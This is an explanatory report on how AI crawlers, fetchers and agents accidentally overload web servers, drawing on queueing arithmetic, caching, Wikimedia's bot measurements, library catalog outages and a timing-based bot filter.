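# Accidental overload and breakage caused by AI agents and other automated clients

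## How automated requests overload or break systems built for people

Accidental overload occurs when programs send a computer system more requests than it can handle, without anyone intending harm. Accidental breakage occurs when a single message stops a device whose software cannot process it. Neither problem is new, and search engines' programs strained small websites in the 1990s, but AI has multiplied the sources. Companies collect web pages to train language models, chatbots look up pages while composing answers, and AI agents write code, compare prices or fill in forms, often making many requests for one task. The systems that receive these requests often date from a time when their visitors were people, who read one page before opening the next, or a few well-known machines whose behavior the operators had learned.

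### Clients, servers and bots

A client is a program that sends requests, and a server is a machine that answers them. When someone looks up a novel in a town library's online catalog, the browser is the client and the library's computer is the origin server, the machine that holds the catalog or computes pages from it. Many sites put a cache, which stores finished copies of pages, in front of the origin server. The catalog's home page is the same for everybody, so the cache can serve one copy thousands of times without using the origin server. But a search for sea stories from 1951, sorted by author, may produce a page that nobody has requested all year. In that case the cache has no copy, which engineers call a cache miss, so the origin server must search its database and build the page.

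A bot is a client that runs without a person controlling it. A crawler is a bot that visits pages in bulk and would, over time, copy the library's whole catalog. Google's Googlebot does this for a search index. DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, reports in *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) that Meta-ExternalAgent gathers text to train Meta's AI models. A fetcher is a bot that retrieves a page on demand to answer one user's question. When someone asks ChatGPT whether the library opens on Sundays, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User requests the page with the opening hours.

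An AI agent uses a language model to choose a series of actions. If a user tells it to find and reserve the novel, it may run a search, try another under a different spelling, open several catalog entries and finally fill in a reservation form. A scanner sends test messages to the devices on a network to identify them or check them for security flaws. The town's IT department might run one overnight to list every printer and door controller in the building.

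Companies and researchers define these categories differently. *FP-Agent*, a study of how to recognize AI programs that browse the web, divides AI bots into training crawlers, search crawlers, assistant crawlers and browsing agents. Its "assistant crawlers" are roughly what others call fetchers. DataDome uses "AI agent" for nearly all AI bots, including training crawlers, which greatly affects what its statistics mean.

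The bots all make requests without pausing to read as a person would, unless their makers built in a pause. One question from a person can also lead to many automated requests. In *The web’s top user?*, published by IBM, the company's research engineer Sandi Besen estimated that a research agent makes about 20 searches for a single query.

### Exhaustion and fault

Automated clients bring systems down in two ways, exhaustion and faults. Exhaustion happens when more work arrives than the system can do, even though each request would get a normal reply if it came alone. The system may run out of processor time, memory, database connections or network bandwidth, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. A fault happens when one unexpected message puts a device into an error state. Scanners cause this in some of the small controllers that run pumps and conveyors.

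Exhaustion and faults also need different remedies. Slowing traffic or adding machines relieves exhaustion, and an exhausted system usually recovers once requests drop, unless clients prolong the overload by retrying failed requests. Limiting the number of requests does little against a fault, because a client that sends one message a day can still trigger it. The device may then stay down until someone restarts it.

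Exhaustion also tends to come suddenly. A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. Take a server that works on one request at a time and can complete μ requests a second on average, while λ requests a second arrive at random moments. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean response time T, waiting included, is:

**T = 1 / (μ − λ)**

The response time depends only on the spare capacity, the gap between what the server could do and what arrives. Multiplying T by the arrival rate gives the average number of requests inside the system at any moment, each of which takes up memory and a connection. For a server with a capacity of 10 requests a second:

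| Arrivals per second | Mean response time | Average number of requests in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| 9 | 1 second | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 9 to 9.9, traffic grows by a tenth but the wait grows tenfold, because requests come in clumps. A server with plenty of spare capacity clears each clump before the next arrives, but a server near its limit doesn't. An operator whose site has run comfortably at half capacity for years therefore gets little warning before waits rise sharply.

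At 10 or more arrivals a second, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable length. With 12 arrivals and 10 completions a second, the backlog grows by two requests every second. After a minute, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 seconds. Many clients will have given up by then, and the server may go on building pages that nobody will receive. Real servers handle many requests in parallel, and real traffic is less regular than the model assumes. The numbers will therefore differ from site to site, but waits still rise steeply near capacity.

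heise online's *AI crawlers can overload servers* reports measurements of AI bot traffic from April to July 2025 by Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for its customers and also sells bot controls. One crawler peaked at around 1,000 requests a minute, or about 17 a second, which is more than the server in the example could take. A fetcher reached 39,000 requests a minute on a single website, or 650 a second, although crawlers sent 80 percent of the AI bot traffic that Fastly saw. A large online shop might handle 17 requests a second without trouble. But heise online notes that even a short spike could cause slowdowns and timeouts on sites that run a database query for each page or let visitors search stored program code.

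### Accident or attack

An overload is accidental if the people running the client want the server's content or services and do not intend to stop it working. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, by contrast, many machines send requests at once to make a site unavailable. Accidental overloads can still result from carelessness, such as when an operator sets no limit on a crawler's speed or never checks whether it is overloading the sites it visits.

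Accidental overload and a deliberate attack can look the same to a server's operator. A typical log records each request's time, network address, page, outcome and User-Agent, the text a client uses to identify itself. The log doesn't show the purpose of a request, and a client can give a false name. DataDome found that in January and February 2026, senders impersonated Meta-ExternalAgent more often than any other AI bot, with ChatGPT-User second. Requests under Meta's name may therefore come from Meta's crawler or from someone impersonating it.

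IP addresses help identify bots when a company publishes the ranges its bots use, but heise online reports that Fastly's analysts found no standardized way to verify bots. Personal agents are even harder to identify by address. Meta's agent Muse works in a browser on a rented machine in a data center, and *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 99.3 percent of requests in a sample of its traffic came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A task done for one person therefore looks like bulk automation if the site checks only the address. Timing gives some clues, since Muse's traffic rose and fell with its users' day rather than following a crawl schedule. Still, when a site's operator blames an outage on AI companies, the claim is usually an inference that is only as reliable as the names, addresses and traffic patterns it is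 based on.

### How much traffic is automated

The best-known figure for bot traffic comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web. On June 3, 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that bots now made 57.5 percent of requests for web content. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported that he had expected bots to overtake people in 2027 and attributed the earlier date to the growth of agents.

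The count covers complete requests that reach websites on Cloudflare's own network, according to Cloudflare's *HTTP requests*. Cloudflare gives each request a score, and its *Bot classes* defines scores from 1 to 29 as "likely automated" and 30 to 99 as "likely human". The result is an estimate, and Prince called the classification "a bit messy".

The figure is also an estimate for only one kind of request. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the public dashboard behind it, labels it a share of requests for HTML pages, the core text documents of web pages, excluding the images, scripts and other files that a browser loads with them. When requests of every kind are counted, bots account for a minority instead of a majority. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of Cloudflare's numbers, puts their share at 34.79 percent in June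 and 35.49 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year earlier. Both June figures can be right if people's clients send about two and a half times as many total requests per HTML page as bots do, which is plausible because browsers load images and many crawlers skip them.

The critics have a point about how Cloudflare presented its bot traffic figure. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of presenting a figure for HTML as a fact about all online traffic. "Lying" is a strong word, but the restriction to HTML did get lost. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear left it out again in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, where they wrote that more than half of traffic on the Internet is now non-human.

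The claim that bots overtook people in 2026 is even weaker. Cloudflare's review of 2025, as reported by the trade publication PPC Land, attributed 43.5 percent of that year's HTML requests to people. By this measure, bots were already ahead in 2025, and the human share had fallen by only one percentage point when Prince made his announcement.

Cloudflare's categories also give little support to the idea that agents caused it. In 2025, non-AI bots made 47.9 percent of HTML requests and AI bots made 4.2 percent. Googlebot, which serves both search and AI, was counted separately at 4.5 percent. TechnologyChecker found that 47.62 percent of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 was for training and 3.66 percent was for "user action", the retrieval of pages at a user's request. Agents that use an ordinary browser without identifying themselves can escape these categories, so the true share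 for agents is probably higher, though nobody seems to know by how much.

Botcrawl argues that Cloudflare counts too few bots, because it mistakes automation that looks human enough for people. Rynne Whitnah of IBM said on the company's podcast that Google serves some pages to people from its own cache, which probably lowers the figure for human traffic.

Bots' share of all requests averaged 35.16 percent from September 1 to 23, 2026, then jumped on September 24 and averaged 39.63 percent for the rest of the month. The jump appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. That seems the most likely explanation, though Cloudflare had not posted one by October 1. If Cloudflare did change its classification, the change raised the measured share by almost as much as a year of growth had.

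DataDome counts the requests that AI bots send to its customers, more than 400 enterprises. It recorded nearly 25 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5 percent more than in the second. The company calls them AI agent requests, but two Meta crawlers, one for training and one for search answers, sent 12.4 billion of them, or 49.7 percent. Agents that work through a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, according to Pogorelec, which is under 1 percent of an average month's total. That was up from 12.5 million in August, and Muse, fully available only from September 22, accounted for a third of the September figure. These totals would also rise if DataDome gained a few large customers.

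HUMAN Security, another security firm, reports similar growth from a small base. Its data, cited in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), show that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 percent in a year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same firm's report, adds that this traffic remained a tiny percentage of the total. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) also suggests that agent traffic is small. It recorded uninvited visitors to a publicly accessible test site for four months in early 2026. The visitors included scraping tools, search and AI crawlers and security scanners, but none clearly matched the AI agents studied in the paper. However, this was a research site with little for an agent to do.

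Estimates of bots' overall share of traffic vary widely. Thales, a French technology group, puts it at 53 percent and dates the crossover to 2023, while Fastly reported 29 percent in December 2025. Much of the variation arises because each firm sees only part of the web, and a firm that guards login pages and checkouts sees the places where bots gather. All five companies also benefit from high estimates because they sell products to detect, block or manage bots, and Cloudflare offers a system that lets sites charge crawlers for access. Readers should therefore check what a figure counts before relying on it. The rise over time in both Cloudflare's and DataDome's series is easier to trust than any single percentage.

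### Errors of bot detection

All these statistics depend on telling bots from people, and detection can miss bots or mistake people for bots. The evidence that it misses bots is fairly good. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers in four configurations to 10,000 popular websites, 40,000 visits in all. The sites blocked 15 percent of visits by Chromium in headless mode (without a visible window) and 7 percent in the other configurations. Three quarters of the blocks that only headless Chromium met resulted from its headers alone, the lines a client sends with a request to describe itself.

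A DataDome test found even weaker defenses, with 65.3 percent of 21,491 sites letting all ten test bots through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). But neither result directly measures how many bots a detector mistakes for people, because a site may recognize a bot and admit it anyway. An earlier experiment, described by Gundelach and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this. Venugopalan and colleagues sent traffic from 20 bot services to a test site, and between 45 and 53 percent of it evaded detection.

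Far less is known about people whom detectors mistake for bots. The study by the Bamberg researchers Gundelach and colleagues, which produced the 7 to 15 percent figure, doesn't measure the error rate for human visitors. Every visit in the study was automated, so the blocks were either correct detections or had other causes. Osmonbekov misreads the figure by presenting it as detection systems "misfiring on real traffic".

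### Requests and load

Some requests take far more computing than others, so even a perfect count of requests would not measure the strain on a server. Suppose a cached page takes 1 millisecond of computing and a page built from the database takes 100. Out of 100 requests, people send 65, including 5 for uncached pages, and bots send 35, including 20 for uncached pages. The people's requests take 560 milliseconds and the bots' take 2,015, so the bots send 35 percent of the requests but cause 78 percent of the work. These numbers are invented, but Tech Times notes a similar pattern at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, where bots account for a far larger share of the most resource-intensive traffic than of page views.

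A bot that requests only cached pages adds almost no load. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Gary Illyes Warns AI Agents Will Create Web Congestion* reports that Illyes, who works on Google's search team, has argued that crawling itself uses few resources and pointed to "expensive database calls" as a problem. Google runs one of the largest crawlers, so he is not a neutral source, and the distinction helps little if every page on a site needs a database call. Bandwidth is a separate concern, since one video can use more of it than a thousand pages of text.

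Daily averages also hide bursts. A crawler that requests 86,400 pages from one site in a day sends one request a second if it spreads them evenly. If it sends them all within an hour, the rate is 24 a second, and a server that can handle only 10 fails.

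## Wikimedia: crawlers and the cost of rarely read pages

Some of the best figures on the load that cache misses cause come from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and its sister projects. The sites receive about 25 billion page views a month. One of them, Wikimedia Commons, held 144 million freely licensed images, videos and other files in early 2025. The Foundation designed its network to handle sudden crowds of readers who all want the same article, but crawlers strain it by requesting many pages that hardly anyone reads.

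### The path of a request

Wikimedia keeps its data in two core data centers in the United States and runs five smaller caching centers around the world. When a reader in Brazil opens an article, the request goes to the caching center in São Paulo. *Running Wikipedia on bare metal* (Mouzeli, 2026), a talk by a Wikimedia Foundation reliability engineer, describes how a caching center handles a request. A program called HAProxy decrypts the request and applies any rate limits. A caching program called Varnish then looks for a finished copy of the page in memory, which holds the most requested pages. If Varnish finds nothing, another program searches the larger cache on disk. The caching centers answer more than 90 percent of requests without forwarding them to a core data center.

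The rest go to a core data center, where MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, builds the page from stored pieces and queries the database for whatever is missing. The page goes back to São Paulo, where the cache keeps a copy for the next reader in the region. Images and videos have their own caching servers. If those servers don't have a file, it comes from a storage system that holds about 874 terabytes, not counting thumbnails.

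This arrangement works because readers' interests overlap. In an earlier talk, *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black*, Mouzeli (2025) cited the common rule that 80 percent of traffic goes to 20 percent of the content. News events are harder for a cache because editors keep changing the article everyone is reading, and each change makes the stored copies out of date. Even so, the network coped when the election of Pope Leo XIV was announced in May 2025 and traffic peaked at 800,000 requests a second, about six times the usual level.

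The cache can serve few of the requests from a crawler that works through a whole site. The crawler may request each article once, including thousands that nobody else in the region has opened for weeks. Mouzeli described bots that fetched everything under the letter A one day and Bollywood actors the next. Engineers can't cache the right pages in advance because they don't know which pages a bot will request.

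### How a little traffic becomes a lot of work

Suppose people send a site 100 requests a second and the cache serves 90 percent of them, leaving 10 for the origin server. A crawler then adds 20 requests a second, mostly for rarely read pages, and the cache serves only 20 percent of these. The other 16 go to the origin. Total traffic rises by 20 percent, but the origin's load rises by 160 percent, from 10 to 26 requests a second.

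The same calculation works for any site:

**Relative increase in origin load = (crawler requests ÷ people's requests) × (crawler's miss rate ÷ people's miss rate)**

In the example, this is 0.2 × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) = 1.6. People's miss rate is in the denominator, so the more of people's requests a cache answers, the larger the relative increase in the origin's load when a crawler arrives. If the cache had answered 95 percent of people's requests, the same crawler would have raised the origin's load from 5 to 21, an increase of 320 percent. An operator who relied on a good cache and bought a small origin server is therefore especially vulnerable to overload by crawlers.

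A crawler can also make people's requests miss the cache. A full cache must discard something to store a new page, and many caches discard whatever has gone longest without a request, a rule called least recently used (LRU). Each page the crawler fetches enters the cache as the most recently used item, although nobody may ever request it again, and can displace an article that a reader would have opened ten minutes later. To represent this effect, the last row of the table uses an assumed drop from 90 to 85 percent in the share of people's requests answered from the cache.

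| Situation | Requests per second | Answered from cache | Sent to the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| People and crawler | 120 | 94 | 26 |
| People and crawler, with readers' pages pushed out | 120 | 89 | 31 |

Engineers knew about this problem years before chatbots became widespread. *Realistic Traffic Generation for Web Robots* (2017) warned that robots' widely varying requests can hurt cache performance, and presented a tool that generates artificial robot traffic for testing caches.

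### Wikimedia's measurements

On April 1, 2025, Foundation employees Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto published *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, the source of the figures that most later discussions cite. They reported that bandwidth used to download multimedia files had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, and attributed most of the growth to programs that collect images from Commons to train AI models. They also reported that bots caused at least 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic, meaning requests that the caches couldn't answer, but only about 35 percent of page views.

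By those shares, bots added about 54 percent to the page views that people made but nearly tripled the expensive traffic. If one in ten of all page views missed the cache, bots would have missed on roughly 19 percent of their page views and people on 5 percent. This estimate is rough because the Foundation may not have measured expensive traffic in page views. Still, it suggests that the average bot at Wikimedia misses the cache much less often than the crawler in the example above, which missed 80 percent of the time. That is plausible because some bots request popular pages too.

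The team found the bots almost by chance while migrating its systems, when it noticed that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code in web pages that browsers normally execute. Many simple crawlers download a page's text and ignore its code. Identifying bots this way misses any crawler that uses a real browser, which is one reason to treat the 65 percent as a minimum. It also misclassifies people who have switched off JavaScript as bots, though there are probably few of them.

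The JavaScript test can't distinguish an AI company's crawler from a search engine's or a researcher's, so the 65 percent covers all bots. The evidence that AI companies are behind the growth is its timing, the demand for images and what engineers see in their logs. I find no good alternative explanation for most of the growth, but the post doesn't break down bot traffic by purpose.

Newer figures are scarce. Petrillo and Müller repeated the numbers in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, slides for a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and in 2026 Mouzeli still cited the 50 percent increase. Both sources described it as growth in bandwidth generally, without limiting it to multimedia. They seem to be repeating the April 2025 finding, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence that growth continued or stopped.

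Mouzeli added that bots fetching uncached content had at times used up the capacity of the links between Wikimedia's data centers. When a caching center does not have the requested content, the request goes over these links to the core servers, so bulk reading can exhaust the network even while the servers have processor time left.

### The hour after Jimmy Carter's death

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day. Wikimedia could handle that, but many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and a few of Wikimedia's connections to the Internet were full for about an hour. Pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted traffic.

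People caused this spike, but according to Mueller and colleagues, bots' steady downloading had already used up capacity that the Foundation kept for such events. For example, if a connection can carry 100 units of traffic and ordinary use takes 40, a popular video that adds 50 brings the total to 90, which fits. If scraping has raised ordinary use to 60, the same video brings the total to 110 and the connection fills up.

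The explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't give the capacity of the connections or the bots' share of their traffic, so readers can't check whether the video alone would have filled them a year earlier. The papal announcement five months later also pushed bandwidth to about twice its normal level, 134 gigabits a second, and Mouzeli counted it as a success. The outcome probably depends largely on which connections a surge hits and how quickly engineers can reroute the traffic.

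### An experiment with a Varnish cache

Wikimedia's figures come from a live site, where nobody can hold human traffic constant while adding bots. For *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore built a prototype content delivery network modeled on Wikimedia's architecture. They sent controlled amounts of synthetic AI traffic, which imitated a scan across many pages, to its Varnish cache and measured the miss rate, or how often the cache lacked a requested page. The miss rate doubled when AI traffic made up 25 percent of requests and tripled at 100 percent, according to a summary in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* by Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026).

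If AI requests come on top of people's requests, a 25 percent share means that total traffic has grown by a third. With twice the cache miss rate, the origin server handles about 2.7 times its former load.

The two results together are also weak evidence that AI requests pushed pages people wanted out of the cache. If the 100 percent case was a run with AI traffic alone, then AI requests missed the cache three times as often as human ones. A mix of one quarter AI requests and three quarters human requests should then miss 1.5 times as often as human traffic alone, provided neither affects the other. The measured factor was 2. Displaced pages are the obvious candidate for the difference, though some of it could have other causes, such as the AI traffic having the whole cache to itself in the 100 percent case.

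Measurements from a working network suggest a smaller effect so far. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Wildani and Ahmad compared the share of requests answered from the cache on one Cloudflare machine with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify. The share was clearly lower with the crawlers included, but they called the impact "still relatively limited". Wildani is also an author of the Varnish study, and Cloudflare sells bot controls, so it had little reason to understate the effect. A cache that serves many popular sites may handle crawlers better than a prototype under a synthetic scan.

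### Changing the cache

One remedy is to replace LRU with a rule such as S3-FIFO, which puts new pages in a small trial area and moves them to the main cache only if someone requests them again. Most pages fetched by a crawler are therefore dropped without displacing anything useful. *Beyond Bot Labels* (Kim, Seo and Jeong, 2026) reports that in the Varnish study, S3-FIFO and two other rules, SIEVE and ARC, preserved the hit rate for people during AI scans, although the overall hit rate still fell.

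In the table above, a better rule would bring the origin's load from 31 back to 26, but not to the original 10, because the crawler would still request pages that were not worth keeping in the cache. The change is worthwhile for readers, since it needs only new software, but it would be of limited help to an origin server already near its capacity.

Wildani and Ahmad expect separate caches for AI traffic to work best in the long term. A fetcher getting a page for a waiting user could use a large cache that is slightly slower than the one for people. Training crawlers can wait much longer, so a site could serve them from slow storage or queue their requests until its servers were less busy. Queuing could reduce the load on the origin servers at busy times, which a new rule for what the cache discards can't do.

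But separate caches require the operator to know which requests come from bots. Kim and colleagues tested how much the name a client declares in its User-Agent helps, using six months of logs from a Polish online shop in 2019 and 2020. They replayed 12.7 million requests through a simulated cache. When a shopper's request missed because a page had been pushed out of the cache, they attributed the miss to the visit that had displaced the page. The worst 1 percent of visits caused 48.8 percent of these misses, and about half of that came from visits whose User-Agent didn't identify a bot. Sorting traffic by declared name would therefore have left many of the misses caused by the worst visits in place, though some of those visits may have been heavy use by real shoppers, and the logs predate today's AI crawlers. Mouzeli said that bots visiting Wikimedia pose as Googlebot or as people and route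 their requests through home internet connections.

Another suggestion is to cache everything. Staff at a developer event in May 2025 judged this too expensive, though nobody there had worked out the exact cost, according to notes published as the Wikimedia Foundation's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025). The text in Wikipedia's databases takes up only about 500 gigabytes, but finished pages are larger than their source text, and each exists in several versions for different languages, devices and forms of compression. A small change in a web address also counts as a new page, and old revisions multiply the number again. After every edit, the caches would have to replace copies that perhaps no one would read.

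### Bulk downloads instead of crawling

Wikimedia has long offered Wikipedia's text in dumps, large files that crawlers can download instead of visiting pages one by one. A few days after the Foundation's post, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that there was "no excuse for crawling Wikipedia" when bulk downloads were available (Willison, 2025).

Companies had an excuse for crawling images and videos, though, because they had no approved way to get a current copy in bulk. When the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, republished the post by Mueller and colleagues, a team member who writes as HaeB pointed out that the Foundation had offered no public dump of Commons media for over a decade. HaeB also found no such product at Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for large users. HaeB added a concern unrelated to AI: Wikimedia's principles support anyone's right to copy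 its projects and run them elsewhere, but people can make little use of that right if they can't download the files.

Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the post, replied that bots also scraped content already available in the dumps or through Enterprise. She argued that crawler operators want tools that work on every website and have little interest in a special method for Wikimedia. At the May event, staff said that text dumps hadn't helped with bots, so they didn't expect image dumps to help either.

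I think both sides are right about different figures. The objection applies to the 50 percent growth in media bandwidth, where no bulk alternative existed. Müller's reply is strongest for the 65 percent, which covers bot traffic across all the projects, including text that companies could have downloaded in bulk. Staff also drew too strong a conclusion from the reply, because the fact that some bots ignore the text dumps doesn't show how many more would crawl without them. An image dump might persuade a few heavy users to stop even if most carried on.

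Some heavy users would have welcomed one. A participant at the May event said that Wikimedia Finland, a local Wikimedia organization, had once downloaded all of Commons for a project to find duplicate photos. The download was about a petabyte and took three months, and the group expected to do it again.

Companies add to the demand by carelessly duplicating downloads. Petrillo and Müller reported that several teams at one large company may each take the same data, because nobody there has an overview of the company's traffic. A data dump wouldn't fix this unless the teams knew the dump existed. Talking to the companies may help, since staff at the May event said the April post had changed at least two or three conversations with them.

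In April 2025 the Foundation also revised its rules for bots, and in 2026 it introduced broader request limits. The 2025 rules recommended using dumps where suitable and asked bots fetching media to use at most two connections at once and 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying the 874 terabytes of media would take almost nine years. Wikimedia Finland's download averaged about 40 times that speed. Müller said the Foundation would make exceptions for users who needed higher limits, and a colleague said it was considering new dumps and rate-limited access to the images.

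## Libraries, museums and small websites slowed or taken offline by bots

The kind of crawling that strains Wikimedia can stop a smaller site. In December 2024, staff at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill kept getting an error message about heavy load from their library's online catalog. It was finals week, when many students look up sources for term papers, but Panitch (2025), in *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, reports that the logs showed 500 or more simultaneous searches, when heavy use normally meant about 100. A team of at least seven people spent almost a week working out how to stop the traffic, and many libraries, museums and hobby sites have no such team.

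### Why search pages create endless addresses

A library catalog can produce far more pages than it has records. Readers narrow a search with filters, which librarians call facets, such as language, subject, date or branch. Each combination of filters has its own web address. If a search offers 30 filter options that can each be on or off, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion addresses for a single search term. Sort orders and page numbers multiply the total. Some sites also list the filters in the address in the order the reader chose them, so one combination of five filters can have 120 addresses.

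People never notice how many filtered pages a site can generate because they pick a few filters and stop. A simple crawler follows every link it finds, and every filtered page links to further filters. An events calendar can have the same effect, since each month's page links to the next month even if it has no events. A crawler can follow those links to pages for dates in the next century without reaching a last page.

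Nearly all of these pages miss the cache, so the origin server has to run a database query for each one, and queries with many filters can be very slow. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how slow responses at UNC lengthened the queue and led to repeated queries. On December 4 the catalog received 648,861 requests, 140,104 of which applied 15 or more filters. Searches for "Finnish" and "music" rose from about 15 in all of November to 11,329 that day.

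Requests averaged 7.5 a second that day, a load that a server sending cached pages would handle easily. People send Duke University's library catalog about one request a second. Bots were sending more than 40 a second when the catalog stopped working, according to Duke University Libraries' *Impact of Bots*.

Jason Casden, who heads software development at UNC's libraries, said the crawlers spent days retrieving the same records through different paths. Duke's librarians think some of the crawling may be accidental, because their catalog has "essentially infinite links to follow". The problem isn't specific to AI. Google wrote in December 2024 guidance, which Casden and colleagues quote, that filtered navigation was by far the most common source of excessive crawling that site owners reported to it.

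### Two surveys from 2025

Two surveys in April 2025 examined how common these bot problems were. In one, the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members, which run online archives of research papers and theses. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses, with 22 from Canada and the United States, 22 from Europe and most of the others from Latin America, Asia and Australasia. According to a summary by Amell (2025), more than 90 percent of respondents had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, which led to slowdowns or outages.

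Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports on a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, which works on online access to galleries, libraries, archives and museums. The lab sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people in the field. Forty-three institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania answered, and Weinberg followed up with 17 of them by interview or email. Thirty-nine of the 43 had seen their traffic rise. Of these, 27 attributed the rise at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not think so, and two couldn't tell.

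According to Weinberg's summary, 27 respondents blamed bots gathering AI training data. The questionnaire's title mentioned AI, but its questions referred only to "bot traffic", so an institution dealing with a search engine's crawler could truthfully have answered yes. There was also no question about whether a site had gone offline, and some respondents had detected bots but noticed no harm.

Both surveys probably overstate how common the problem is, because institutions in trouble had more reason to answer. Weinberg acknowledges a strong response bias, and COAR (2025) told members in its invitation that AI bots could cause outages. For example, if 100 of 500 surveyed institutions had a bot problem, and 40 of those 100 answered but only 4 of the other 400 did, 91 percent of the answers would report a problem that 20 percent of the institutions had. These numbers are invented, and the real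 bias may be much smaller. The surveys show that dozens of institutions on several continents had similar trouble, but they can't show what share of all libraries was affected.

In an informal survey that UNC ran in March 2025, a lower share of respondents, 65 percent, were fighting bot traffic or had degraded service. The difference may come from the wording of the questions, since a repository can regularly encounter aggressive bots without having a problem when surveyed.

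In January 2026, COAR followed its survey with a website of advice, which UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) describes. Other reports from 2026 mostly concern individual sites. Stroshane (2026) wrote in *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* that the American Library Association was receiving reports of bots running automated searches of library catalogs. In November, Maimann's *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (2026) described academic library sites that slowed or crashed. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the owner of a database of charitable donors, with 1.5 million pages, counted 214 page loads by bots for each one by a person during a week in August. These accounts show that the problem has continued, but not whether it affects a larger share of institutions than in 2025.

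### How institutions decide that a bot serves AI

Some bots identify themselves, and one GLAM-E respondent's dashboard tracked ten of these, including bots from Amazon, Anthropic and Apple. Staff have to detect the others by their behavior. A person typically looks at a museum object for six to eight seconds and then follows one link or leaves, while a bot may download every version of the image and follow all the links at once. Like Wikimedia's JavaScript test, these differences separate bots from people but don't show who operates a bot, and Weinberg calls that attribution "more art than science".

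At UNC, the most damaging traffic was the hardest to attribute. The heavy traffic of spring 2024 came from cloud providers, and some of it identified itself as AI crawlers such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. The much larger wave that autumn came from home internet addresses and identified itself as an ordinary browser. Casden and colleagues think the timing strongly suggests a connection to AI training, but they write that they can't definitively attribute the traffic to any organization or purpose. Weinberg's respondents also had trouble with search engine bots, some of which sent thousands of requests within minutes.

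Most institutions didn't count bots before their first outage, so they often can't say when bot traffic began to grow. Google Analytics, a common tool for measuring visits, leaves out known bots by default but still counts many others. One collection first reported a million visits for March 2025, then cut the number to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. Weinberg told The Scholarly Kitchen that staff may not notice a swarm of bots that raises a server's load from 15 to 35 percent, and that they learn of the problem when a later swarm raises it to 90 percent.

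### The Community Science Institute and Logrip

The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, publishes measurements of the region's water quality. Anyone may use the data, and the institute offers bulk download tools. Crawlers went through the web pages anyway, slowing the server for human visitors. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP*, used the institute's logs to develop and test a filter. The logs contained more than 150,000 page requests from around the world over 20 days.

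That is about 7,500 requests a day, or one every 11.5 seconds. Even a small server can normally handle that rate if the requests arrive evenly, so the slowdown probably came from bursts of requests, pages that take a lot of server resources to generate, or both.

Logrip, the filter, looks only at the timing of requests. With its default settings, it blocks an IP address that meets any of four conditions:

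- It sends more than 100 requests in a day.
- It is active for more than six hours in a day, counted from the first request to the last, minus the longest gap.
- It visits on more than five consecutive days and is active for more than four hours a day.
- It averages more than 40 requests a day and also sends more than 40 in a minute.

Logrip then applies the same scoring to groups of neighboring addresses, first in blocks of 256 and then in blocks of 65,536. This catches a data center that spreads its requests over many machines. An ordinary rate limit on each address would have missed most of the requests in the institute's logs.

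People can meet these conditions too. By Logrip's measure, someone who opens one page an hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. is active for seven hours, long enough to be blocked. A class of 25 pupils sharing their school's IP address would pass 100 requests if each opened five pages.

Hoetzlein calculated that the filter would have removed 94 percent of the institute's traffic, and noted that this agreed with an estimate that bots sent 80 to 95 percent of it. The agreement is weak support because the estimate came from looking for regular patterns in plots of the same logs, and Hoetzlein designed the filter's rules to catch those patterns. If bots sent only 80 percent of the traffic, 20 of every 100 requests came from people, and the filter would have removed at least 14 of those 20. It could have spared every person's requests only if bots sent at least 94 percent of the traffic, and the logs contain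 no independent record of which requests came from bots.

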